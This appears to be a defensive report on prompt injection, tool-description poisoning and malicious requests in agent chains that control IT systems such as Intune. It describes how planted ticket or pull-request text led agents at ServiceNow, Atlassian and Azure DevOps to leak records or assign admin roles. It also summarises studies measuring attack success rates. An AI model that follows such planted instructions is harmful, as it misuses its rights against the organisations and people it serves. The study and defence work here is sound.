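# Prompt injection and malicious requests in agent pipelines that control IT systems

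## How an IT request reaches a managed device through several agents

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct it. It now concerns IT departments in particular because companies let chains of AI agents do their support work. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads text, chooses an action and reads the outcome. A chain of agents can take in a support ticket, sort it, and change the affected accounts and laptops. The chain ends at a device-management platform, such as Microsoft Intune or Jamf Pro, which configures, locks and wipes an organisation's devices remotely.

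Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for overseeing them, since May 2026. That count includes all kinds of agents, only some of which can access IT systems. In late 2025, Microsoft announced several agents in Intune, its device management product, including one that turns written requirements into device policies and one that identifies devices for removal. It also told administrators to expect approval requests from agents as well as people.

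Someone can get a harmful instruction into such a chain by planting it in text that an agent will read, or by submitting it openly as a request through the normal channel. In both cases, it follows the same route as a legitimate ticket.

### One honest ticket

In this example, a company manages 5,000 laptops, most of them Windows machines enrolled in Intune. An employee reports that someone stole her laptop on a train. The company built its pipeline to handle such tickets without a technician, and the first version requires no human approval at any step. The report passes through six components.

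| Component | What it receives | What it passes on | Account it acts under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake by portal, email or chat | The employee's description, with any attachment or quoted mail | A ticket with fixed fields and free text | The employee's own in the portal and in chat; for email, only a sender's address |
| Routing agent | The ticket, next to the company's standing instructions | Subtasks in its own words | Its own, with rights in the ticket system |
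| Specialist agent for devices | A subtask, a list of tools, the results of earlier calls | A tool call | Its own, with rights on the tool server |
| Tool server | A tool's name and its arguments | A request to Intune | An application registered with Intune |
| Intune's programming interface | A device identifier, some options, an access token | A command | The platform's own |
| Laptop | The command | Its status | The operating system's, with full rights |

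The portal, email and chat differ in how reliably they identify who wrote a request. The portal requires a sign-in, so the ticket system can fill in the requester's name automatically. Anyone who knows the support address can send an email, and a forwarded message can include text from people outside the company. Chat users are signed in too, but they paste in text from elsewhere. After intake, only a field or two in the ticket records these differences, and the free text looks the same whichever way it came.

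A routing agent, which many papers call the orchestrator, reads a request, splits it into subtasks and assigns them to specialist agents. Each specialist handles one kind of work with its own tools. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard multi-agent design, but its version also gives the specialists a shared short-term memory, which matters for security. In the example, the routing agent asks the accounts agent to end the employee's sessions and reset her password, and it asks the device agent to secure the laptop. The device agent therefore works from the routing agent's wording, which doesn't mark the phrases that came from the employee. If the agents share memory, the device agent may also receive the original ticket.

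The device agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function in another system. Many companies send these calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for finding and calling tools offered by a server. The agent's software, called the host in MCP, requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. The model picks a tool and supplies the arguments. Here it might search for devices under the employee's name, find her current laptop and an older one, pick the current one's identifier, and then call the wipe tool. The model receives every result as more text to read.

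Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls this design "model-controlled" and adds that a human should always be able to deny a call. Technical standards use "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements, so the example company still complies with the protocol even though it has no one to deny calls.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and each server receives only the context it needs. This helps protect privacy and keep servers separate, but it also means that the server that orders the wipe has never received the ticket. The server can't rely on earlier requests either, because the July 2026 version of the standard made the protocol stateless, so each request has to be complete in itself (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request must include details of the protocol version and the calling software, but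 it has a field for the employee only if the builder adds one.

Servers of this kind are already available. Glama's *Jamf Pro MCP Server v2.0* lists a tool that sends lock, wipe, restart and shutdown commands to Macs and requires confirmation first. If the model can supply that confirmation itself as an argument in the tool call, the requirement guards against mistakes but gives little protection against instructions planted in text the model reads.

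The tool server next sends a request to Intune, for which it needs a separate credential. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* require a server to accept only access tokens issued for that server and forbid it to pass those tokens to another service. A delegated permission for Intune lets the software act as a signed-in user, while an application permission lets it act "without a signed-in user", as Check Point's *Appendix B* puts it. The application permission is the natural choice here, because the employee is not an Intune administrator and so can't authorize a wipe with her own sign-in, and a pipeline that runs at night has no technician signed in.

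When a request reaches Intune under an application's own credentials, Intune checks the application's permissions but not who asked for the action, whether it accepts or refuses the request. In *Intune Graph resetPasscode from ServiceNow Flow Designer REST step returns 403*, a developer, George56, described a workflow in ServiceNow, a widely used ticket system, that sent Intune such a request to reset a device's passcode. Intune refused because the application lacked a permission.

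According to Microsoft's documentation, the wipe request to Intune contains the device's identifier in the URL, a token in the header, and a few options, such as whether to keep the user's data. It has no field for a requester or a reason. If the request succeeds, Intune returns a response code and no content.

That code does not confirm that the laptop has been wiped. Intune notifies a device to check in, and Sawyer (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Intune*, notes that the action can be delayed if the device is offline or low on battery. If a thief keeps the laptop offline, the data stays on it for the time being, although the pipeline may already have closed the ticket. Once the laptop connects, Intune prioritizes a pending wipe and ignores less drastic pending actions.

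A remote lock might be enough for a stolen Mac, but Microsoft doesn't list one for Windows laptops. The remote actions it lists include locating the device, replacing its disk-recovery key and wiping it, and Prajwal Desai's *How to Remotely lock devices with Intune* confirms that the lock option is greyed out. The example company's procedure for a stolen Windows laptop therefore goes straight to the wipe, so the builder has to give the pipeline its most destructive permission to handle a legitimate ticket.

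### What the platform can do to a laptop

An Intune administrator can reset a company's whole fleet of devices to its factory state, and can also run scripts on every enrolled Windows device as SYSTEM, an account with full rights over the machine (Perez, 2026, *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About*). The same administrator can silently install and remove programs, including security software, and change firewall and credential settings. Jamf Pro gives similar control over Macs and iPhones; its permission list, reproduced in Palo Alto Networks' *Jamf v2*, has separate entries for locking and wiping a computer. Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, ranks these roles level with the administrators of a company's whole Windows domain, and often above them. He argues from client work and gives no counts, but the ranking follows fairly directly from the list of functions. Attackers have already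 used such a platform against Stryker, the medical-technology company that owned it. Intune's console limits a bulk action to 100 devices, so a person using it would need 50 rounds to wipe 5,000 laptops, but a program can skip the console and send one request per device.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token. The routing agent's prompt contains the company's standing instructions followed by the ticket. Nothing in this mechanism forces the model to follow the company's instructions or prevents it from following instructions in the ticket.

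Programmers faced a similar problem with databases. Early web applications pasted a visitor's input into a database command, so an attacker could type a command into a form field and the database would run it. This is called SQL injection. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's input separate so that the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix can't be applied to language models because they have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prefer its operator's instructions, or they can mark outside text as data, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But he thinks it quite possible that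 nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely. His argument is based on how current models work, so a lower attack success rate on a test would not refute it.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early account of indirect prompt injection, the form of the attack that matters most to a ticket pipeline. An application that fetches web pages, documents or emails also fetches any instructions that strangers have written into them, and the paper compares processing such text to running arbitrary code. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. Some of the routes they described depend on the model coming across a poisoned page, but an email delivers the attacker's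 text directly to whatever model processes the mailbox, such as one that handles a support address. The demonstrations were qualitative and the systems date from early 2023, so they show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it succeeds against today's models. The paper's description of language models as "vulnerable gatekeepers" to infrastructure was partly a forecast when it appeared, but it fits the example company's device agent exactly.

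### Four things that people confuse

Direct prompt injection comes from the person talking to the agent. For example, an employee might enter a message in the help-desk chat that is written to look like an IT department notice announcing new rules on who may have administrator rights. The employee is allowed to use the chat but has no authority to set its rules.

In indirect prompt injection, the malicious text is in material the agent reads while working, such as a ticket, web page or tool result. Suppose an honest employee forwards a supplier's email about a faulty printer, and far down in the email is a line instructing automated assistants to exempt a certain laptop from security scans. The employee may never have read that far. The agent that reads the line may have no control over laptops itself, but if it gets a more privileged agent to act, the attack is called a second-order prompt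 injection. Security researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on ServiceNow's agents.

A malicious request is a harmful request that an insider, an impostor or someone using a stolen account makes through the normal channel, without trying to manipulate the model. For example, someone who has bought an employee's password might sign in to the portal and report that employee's laptop stolen, hoping to get the data on it destroyed. The ticket can match, word for word, one from an employee whose laptop really was stolen.

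Jailbreaking means persuading a model to ignore its own rules. For example, an employee asks the chat agent for a program that secretly records a colleague's typing. When the model refuses, he tries again with a story set in a world without restrictions. The model can give him the program without changing any device.

The categories overlap in practice, since a planted text may contain a jailbreak. The vocabulary has also shifted, and Greshake and colleagues still used "prompt injection" for attempts to get round content restrictions. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training may teach a model to refuse a jailbreak and to disregard many planted instructions, but it cannot teach a model to recognise a false theft report when every word of it could be true, so somebody has to check the person making the report.

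### The confused deputy and the missing record

A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. In the stolen-laptop ticket, the pipeline is the deputy. It has the right to wipe devices and uses it for an employee who does not, as the company intended. If an outsider's email contains a planted line that names the finance director's laptop and the agents follow it, the pipeline uses the same right for a stranger. Every technical check still succeeds: the tool server accepts the device agent's token, Intune accepts the application's token, and the laptop accepts Intune's command. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the confused deputy first among the attacks it describes, in a variant that concerns proxy servers. David C thinks the comparison explains prompt injection better than SQL injection does. Programmers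 can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

The components at the end of the chain lack provenance, a record of who wrote each piece of text and which agents and tools it has passed through. For the honest ticket, this record would show that the employee wrote the report in the portal, the routing agent wrote the subtask, and the device identifier came from an inventory search. Intune has none of this information. Perez notes that when an application makes a change, the log contains the application's identifier, but the field for a person's name is empty. An investigator can see from the log that the pipeline wiped the laptop, but not who asked for it. Microsoft is moving Intune's Policy Configuration Agent from a human user's identity to an agent identity. That should make it easier to separate the agent's changes from an administrator's,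 but it doesn't show who made the request.

A builder can carry provenance along, with some care. Requiring a ticket number for the wipe tool is not enough, because the model fills in the arguments, and a misled model can fill in the number of a genuine ticket. The MCP standard's advice on identifiers for stored data applies here too. An identifier confers no right, so the server should check authorisation on every call. In the example, the tool server would fetch the ticket directly from the ticket system and compare the requester with the laptop's registered owner before calling Intune. That would prevent the planted line about the finance director's laptop from triggering a wipe. It would not stop the thief with the bought password, because his ticket carries the owner's name.

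These two cases suggest an order of work for anyone building or judging such a pipeline. The first step is to trace every path from a place where outside text enters to a tool that can do damage, since the other measures depend on that map. Checks on requesters come next, because inspecting the wording of a request does not expose the thief. Limits on what each agent may do come third, and they hold even when a check fails or a model follows an instruction it should have ignored. Detectors, components that inspect text, tool calls or logs and flag or block suspected attacks, are worth adding only after these steps. They will miss some attacks and delay some legitimate tickets. The share of harmless items that a detector flags is its false positive rate. An approval gate, a point at which an action waits until an authorised person accepts it, takes that person's time and belongs on actions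 whose potential damage justifies the wait. Testing comes last and has to cover the whole chain. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful effect the testers defined in advance, such as a wipe command for a company laptop that nobody has lost.

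## Tracing planted text from a ticket to a privileged tool

To find out which tools an outsider's text can reach, a builder lists every field an outsider can write, every agent that reads one of those fields, every agent that those agents can call, and every tool that any of these agents can use. An outsider here is anyone without authority to instruct the pipeline, including nearly all of the company's own employees.

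The first list has to include the ticket's subject line and description, as well as sources that are easier to miss, such as mail quoted beneath a forwarded message, text inside attachments, file names and comments on old tickets. It also has to include the names users give their laptops, because the device agent receives them in search results.

Agents write text as well, so one pass through the lists is not enough. The routing agent writes subtasks, a specialist agent may add a comment to a ticket, and agents with shared memory store notes that other agents read later. The builder can handle this mechanically:

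1. Mark every field an outsider can write.
2. Mark every agent that reads a marked field.
3. Mark every agent that a marked agent can call, and every field that a marked agent can write to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

Every tool that a marked agent can call is then within an outsider's reach. The procedure doesn't account for whether a model would follow a planted instruction, so it overstates the danger on some paths. For the same reason, the map stays valid when the company switches models. The company needs to redraw it only when someone adds a field, an agent or a tool, or changes which agents may call which.

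For the company with 5,000 laptops, part of the map looks like this.

| Text | Who can write it | First agent to read it | Path to the wipe tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the support address, with quoted mail and attachments | Anyone | Routing agent | Through a subtask for the device agent |
| Free text in the portal | Any employee, or someone with an employee's password | Routing agent | Through a subtask for the device agent |
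| A laptop's name in the inventory | The laptop's user, if the company permits renaming | Device agent | Direct |
| A supplier's support page | The supplier, or someone who has altered the page | Device agent, if it can fetch web pages | Direct |
| The description of a tool | Whoever maintains the tool server | Every agent connected to that server | Direct, for the device agent |

All five paths end at the wipe tool without an approval step. The entry for each path should also include whose rights the last agent uses and whether the outsider can read what comes back. An attack on ServiceNow's agents depended on both.

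### Copying a ticket the attacker could not open

In November 2025, The Hacker News reported, the security company AppOmni disclosed a second-order prompt injection against Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI agents. Aaron Costello, then the company's chief of security research, put two ready-made agents on a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads incident tickets and summarises them for sorting. The other can read, create and update records in any table derived from ServiceNow's general task table. Costello also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's.

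1. The ordinary user opened a ticket and put instructions for AI agents in its description. They called for the text of a second ticket, which this user had no permission to read, to go into the new one. They also allowed for the possibility that the reading agent would need another agent's help.
2. The administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the new ticket, which is a routine request.
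3. The sorting agent read the description and took on the extra task, although it had no tool for it.
4. ServiceNow's software for delegating tasks needed a capable agent. A component called the Orchestrator, which searches for suitable agents, found the record-management agent.
5. The record-management agent read the closed ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket.
6. The ordinary user opened that ticket, as its owner may, and read the contents.

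ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped the attacker from opening the second ticket directly, but they did not stop the agent. Unless configured otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the conversation, which in this case was the administrator. The attacker's ticket both carried the planted text and received the data from the second ticket, so the attacker did not need an outside server or an email address.

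Three default settings made the second agent available. The agents' language model has to support agent discovery, and both available models, ServiceNow's own and Azure OpenAI's, did. Agents can call each other only within a team, but ServiceNow automatically grouped all agents on the same channel into one team. Agents also have to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marked them as such when an administrator published them. An administrator who published a harmless summarising agent and a powerful record-editing agent to the same chat window therefore allowed them to call each other, possibly without knowing it.

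According to Costello, a fourth condition must hold for such attacks to succeed, which is that the tools run without asking a person. He recommends supervised execution and separate teams of agents. AppOmni describes the settings as of late 2025 and warns that model support for discovery might change, so a company should check the current values on its own instance.

In other tests, Costello used more elaborate planted text to get an agent to assign roles, including the administrator role, to the attacker's account. This matters more to the laptop company than the copied ticket because an attacker with the administrator role can act openly in the ticket system without planting text, and the agents further down the chain would receive his requests as an administrator's. On an instance that could send mail, Costello also got an agent to email the contents of records to an outside address.

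ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was switched on throughout. The demonstration shows that planted text can get past this protection, but not how often, because AppOmni doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts. AppOmni's article also promotes AgentGuard, a product the company sells to monitor agents for this kind of behaviour. ServiceNow's response still supports the technical account. ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it revised its documentation to explain the risk more clearly.

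That answer leaves the customer responsible for closing the path. A software update won't remove it, because ServiceNow sees nothing to repair. Costello himself told reporters that the fault lay in the default configuration, not the AI.

The same attack would be faster at the laptop company. On ServiceNow, the attacker had to wait for someone with high privileges to send an agent to the ticket. The laptop company's pipeline picks up every ticket automatically and acts under its own privileges, so a privileged agent reads the planted text within minutes of its arrival.

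### One agent with all the tools

A path from planted text to a privileged tool can be dangerous even with only one agent. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated this in June 2025 for the network security company Cato Networks, in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They targeted Jira Service Management, Atlassian's ticket system, and the MCP server Atlassian had released the month before. The attacker, an external user, submitted a ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer later had an AI assistant process the ticket through the MCP server. The assistant followed the instructions with the engineer's rights, collected internal data that the external user should not have seen, and wrote it back into the ticket.

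AppOmni's attacker needed an account inside the company, whereas Cato's used a portal meant for customers and partners. Disabling agent discovery would not stop Cato's attack, because the engineer's assistant could already read internal records and write to the ticket without another agent's help. In both demonstrations, the attacker collected the stolen text from a ticket he was allowed to read, so any agent that replies to tickets could leak data this way.

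Waizel and colleagues also describe a longer path, in a scenario they did not carry out. An attacker takes over a partner's email account and submits a request for a new feature. When a product manager answers it with an AI template, the planted text makes the AI add a comment to every open issue, and each comment contains a link. A day later a tester clicks the link and downloads malware. A map that lists only agents and tools would miss the tester's part in this path.

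Cato, like AppOmni, has a commercial interest, since it sells a service that can block or flag calls to MCP tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* retells the demonstration from a report that Cato shared with the magazine, so it isn't an independent test. Atlassian, however, accepts the basic mechanism. In a note to customers, it describes AI models as "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and warns that an attacker can put a command into a document or web page that the AI reads. It recommends minimal access and human review before any action that changes data. Atlassian also says that using MCP programs with its products is the customer's choice. Both ticket-system vendors therefore leave it to customers to decide which agents may read outside text and what those agents can do afterwards.

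A case from July 2026 shows why the map should treat each tool separately, even when one vendor supplies them all. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes work by Manifold Security on Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a system for managing software projects. A contributor to one project submits a change for review, with a description containing text that the web page doesn't display but an AI agent receives. When the reviewer asks the agent to examine the change, it starts an automated job in a different project, reads a confidential page there and posts its contents where the contributor can see them, using only calls the reviewer is entitled to make.

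To defend against this, Microsoft's server already marked outside text as data before passing it to the model, but only in the tools that return wiki pages and build logs. The tool that returns a proposed change lacked the marking and, according to The Hacker News, still lacked it on 21 July. Someone who asked whether the server had protection against prompt injection could truthfully have been told that it did, even though this tool was exposed. Manifold reproduced the attack with two different agents, both running tools without asking the user, so it doesn't depend on a single model. For the laptop company, the attack also shows that a technician who reads a ticket on screen may not see everything the agent reads.

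### Entries outside the ticket

Tool descriptions are an unusual entry point because the model reads them when it chooses a tool, so no ticket needs to contain anything suspicious. In June 2026 Microsoft described an example in which a finance department's agent has three tools: a database of approved suppliers, a mailbox, and a third-party service that checks bank details. Someone adds an instruction to the third tool's description, telling the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and send a summary along with each request, but leaves the tool's name and visible summary unchanged. In configurations that don't require a new approval for such a change, the new description takes effect immediately.

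An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, includes them in the call, and shows the analyst the plausible answer it receives. The operator of the service keeps the invoices. This requires no break-in, because the company approved the tool, the analyst has access to the invoices, and the server is on the list of permitted destinations.

At the laptop company, the equivalent would be an altered description of the inventory search tool. Every device ticket, even an honest one, would bring that text into the device agent's prompt, and the agent might then choose the wrong laptop to wipe. Checking the ticket's author would not help, because the author did nothing wrong. The map therefore needs an entry for each person or company able to edit a description. Atlassian's note lists this risk as a "rug pull", in which a server's owner makes a harmful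 change after customers have come to trust the server. It adds that an agent can confuse two resources with nearly identical names, so the map also needs an entry for anyone who can add a tool with a misleading name.

A prompt can also start programs on the computer that runs the agent. In a May post, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its software framework for building agents, that let a single prompt open the Windows calculator on that computer. Security researchers customarily open the calculator to prove that they could have started any program. The attack needed no malicious attachment or browser flaw. The agent interpreted the text, chose a tool and filled in the parameters, and the framework passed one of those parameters into code that it then ran.

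MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), the official record of this flaw (CVE-2026-26030), classifies it as code injection and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw was in the filter of a component that stores text for searching, and it affects versions of the Python edition before 1.39.4. It is an ordinary programming error that an update removes, unlike a language model's inability to separate instructions from data.

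Such a flaw changes the map a great deal while it lasts, because the four lists are based on the assumption that an agent can do only what its tools permit. If planted text can start a program on the agent's computer, the attacker can use whatever is on that computer, such as saved passwords and access tokens. Suppose the laptop company runs its routing agent and its tool server on the same machine. The routing agent has no wipe tool, but a program started through it might read the tool server's stored credential for Intune. The map should therefore record which components share a computer.

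The problem affects more than one framework. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, an interface for prototyping agents, that could allow an untrusted web page to trigger code execution on the host. A prototype on an engineer's own computer might not appear on a map of the production pipeline, even though the engineer may be signed in to the same systems.

### Whether a routing agent stops planted text

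A longer path might weaken an attack, since each additional agent has another chance to ignore the planted instruction. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system close to the one in the example. A routing agent hands subtasks to a data agent, which queries a database, and to a messenger agent, which sends email. The database has a public table and a private table containing employees' social security numbers. The data agent can read the private table only while a privileged user is asking the questions.

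The attacker has no such privilege but can write in one text field of the public table, and has to steer all three agents with the text planted there. When a privileged user asks a harmless question, the data agent reads the planted text and retrieves the numbers. Its answer to the routing agent includes an instruction to mail them out, which the routing agent assigns to the messenger agent.

The researchers wrote ten such texts, each in a version that used knowledge of the database's structure and a version that did not. They tested each version with five harmless questions and three database sizes, running every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers went to the attacker's address.

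With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack needed 4 to 9 questions on average to succeed once, depending on the database and the version. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 needed 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked the numbers once in all its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The size of the database made no consistent difference, and hiding its structure from the attacker helped only a little. All five models date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

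Naik and colleagues then removed the messenger agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table. This resembles AppOmni's attack, in which the stolen text ended up in a ticket. The setup also let them directly compare a data agent working alone with the same agent behind a routing agent. For GPT-4.1, without knowledge of the structure, the attack took 167 to 250 questions against the lone data agent and 42 to 63 with a routing agent. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attempt when it worked alone, but with a routing agent it copied the data about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash became somewhat harder to attack with a routing agent. Naik and colleagues call the pattern inconsistent and do not explain why an additional agent should help the attacker. Their results still rule out counting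 a routing agent as a safeguard.

Claude Sonnet 4's results also depend on the attacker's goal. It never emailed the numbers out, but it sometimes copied them into the public table. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that its training made it wary of suspicious email addresses. A company that tests its agents only against attacks that email data out could easily misjudge the risk of a copied ticket, or of a wipe, where no data leaves.

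The most useful result for assigning models to agents is that the attack's success depended on which model had which role. When Claude Sonnet 4 did the routing and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, the attack succeeded about once in 6 to 16 questions. With the models swapped, it failed completely in four of six settings and needed at least 84 questions in the other two. In the first arrangement, GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted instruction in its answer so that it no longer looked like an attack, and Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger model, never received the original wording that might have revealed it.

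The laptop company's device agent also works from the routing agent's paraphrase. The company should therefore not use a small model to sort tickets and rely on a strong model in the device agent to catch planted text that the small one misses. This setup is tempting because sorting looks easy and a small model saves money.

A low success rate offers limited protection because attackers can repeat their attempts. Naik and colleagues calculate that a rate of one in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people, assuming that each person asks one question a day and that every question exposes a privileged agent to the planted text. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts at rate *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 63 percent for 500 attempts at one in 500. An attacker who sends tickets chooses *n*. At one in 56, GPT-4.1's lowest rate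 in the main experiment, 39 tickets would give the attacker slightly more than a 50 percent chance of at least one success.

GPT-4.1 answered 92 to 100 percent of the harmless questions correctly when the database was clean, but only 62 to 78 percent when it contained planted text. A user who receives a strange answer may notice that something is wrong, but the laptop company's pipeline runs at night with nobody reading the agents' answers.

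### Whether distance protects

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) examines how the position of planted text within a single agent's work affects whether an attack succeeds. Rashidi gave the agent 20 tasks, such as finding and summarising a report or checking who has access to a system. Each task naturally took three tool calls. Rashidi placed the planted text in the result of one of the first five calls and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a tool call that took an action. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

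The attack success rate fell from 60 percent at the first position to zero at the fourth. Rashidi also recorded whether the agent had made enough calls to encounter the text, so each rate can be split into the share of trials in which the agent encountered the text and the share of those trials in which it followed the instruction. The last column below is calculated from his counts.

| Position of the planted text | Trials | Agent got that far | Agent followed it | Success rate, all trials | Success rate, where the agent got that far |
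|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The sharp drop after the first position comes mostly from agents that finished early. If the calendar alone answers a question about this week's meetings, the agent never opens the contact list, and text planted there has no effect. Among agents that reached the second result, the success rate was hardly lower than at the first. It looks lower at the third, but seven trials are too few to establish a decline. In one of the two successes there, the agent had called the third tool first. The fourth and fifth positions had no successes because no task required more than three calls.

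Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented 12 of the 18 successful attacks (67 percent). That proportion depends on his planting text equally often at all five positions. An attacker who learned that a company cleans only the first result would use the second. A ticket pipeline also gives the attacker the best position without extra effort, because the routing agent must read the ticket first for every legitimate task. It reads a laptop's name or a supplier's web page later, if at all. Paths on the map that every ticket takes therefore deserve attention before those an agent takes only occasionally.

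Three further experiments tested whether the result depends on the model, the wording or the number of steps allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted texts at any position. At the first position, it answered 9 of the 20 tasks without calling a tool, so only 11 trials tested its resistance, and no successes in 11 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about a quarter. Rewording the same instruction for GPT-4o-mini produced success rates from 25 to 75 percent. Rashidi compared each new wording only with the original, which had succeeded in 60 percent of trials, and none of the differences was statistically significant in groups of 20. The number of steps allowed made almost no difference in the results table, which lists success rates at the first position of 60 percent for three steps, 60 for five and 65 for seven. An overview chart in the same paper contradicts the table,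 showing 10 percent for three steps. Whichever figure is correct, limiting the number of steps is a poor defence because an attack can succeed in two.

### From demonstrations to real victims

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare different kinds of attack. It uses a kill chain, a computer security model that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for a place to interrupt it. The first of its seven stages is initial access, when the planted text enters the model's input. The second, privilege escalation, means jailbreaking the model. In reconnaissance, the model searches for tools and data within reach on the attacker's behalf. Persistence keeps the text available for later sessions, in the agent's memory or in a stored document. Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions to an agent they already influence.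 Lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, users or systems, and actions on objective are the harm itself.

Brodt and colleagues applied the stage model to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their case-by-case listing shows 22 that crossed at least four stages, although the paper's abstract gives at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. None of the three cases from 2023 crossed four stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case crossed more than five stages, and only two involved command and control through the language model itself.

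The increase shows that researchers have learned to build longer attacks and that products now have the memory and connections these attacks need. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, most of them published by researchers who had an interest in demonstrating something new, so their sample doesn't measure how common such attacks are.

The number of stages is also a poor guide to damage. By the paper's definitions, AppOmni's attack crosses four: the text enters through a ticket, stays in the stored record until an agent retrieves it, spreads to a second agent and copies the data. A planted email that gets a laptop wiped would need only three, since the pipeline reads new mail at once and the text doesn't have to remain in storage. The attacker may not need to jailbreak the model either. Brodt and colleagues note that initial access alone may be enough when the attacker wants something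 the model would do anyway, and the device agent wipes laptops as part of its job.

In two of the 36 cases, the outsider's text entered through a form that lets people write to the company, a channel familiar to support departments. In AgentFlayer, a demonstration from August 2025, researchers planted text in a Jira ticket and obtained credentials through Cursor, a programming assistant that read the ticket. The ForcedLeak demonstration a month earlier used a public enquiry form to extract customer records from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. AgentFlayer crossed five stages and ForcedLeak crossed four.

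Brodt and colleagues identify Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, as the first case in their collection with a real financial loss. In November 2024, someone posed as an administrator and got the agent to transfer $47,000. The person wrote to the agent directly, so the case offers no evidence about text passing through a chain of agents.

AppOmni, Cato and Manifold carried out their attacks as proofs of concept, and the Semantic Kernel post documents a vulnerability, not a break-in. In its account of poisoned tool descriptions, however, Microsoft reports that attackers were observed in 2026 using such techniques against a growing range of company agents. Microsoft investigates break-ins for customers, so it is in a position to know, but it gives no count and, by policy, no details of any affected organisation. The finance department in its account illustrates a pattern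 and may not correspond to one real company.

A company also can't infer much from having noticed no such attack. Intune's log looks the same whether planted text or a real theft led to the wipe. The employee whose laptop is wiped will probably report a fault, and the report will enter the same pipeline as a new ticket. To recognise the attack, an investigator needs the text that each agent read before each tool call, so the company has to start saving that text before an attack happens.

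## Checking requests from insiders, stolen accounts and impostors

A false request to "wipe this laptop, it was stolen" can read the same as an honest one, so the laptop company's pipeline can wipe the wrong machine even without prompt injection. Whether the wipe is legitimate depends on who is asking, whether the laptop is theirs, and whether the company allows them to order a wipe.

Attackers differ in what they falsify. An insider signs in under his own name but asks for something he has no right to, such as wiping a colleague's laptop. A thief who signs in with a bought password appears to be the account's owner and has all the owner's rights. An impostor may have no account and ask the support desk for control of someone else's.

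### What a model's refusals contribute

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In its September 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports how four of its models, working as programming agents, handled 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones. The malicious requests included writing malware or software for monitoring people without their consent, and the permitted ones included scanning a network. The models received each request ten times. A separate test contained 112 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen or command line.

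| Model | Malicious programming requests refused | Permitted requests completed | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

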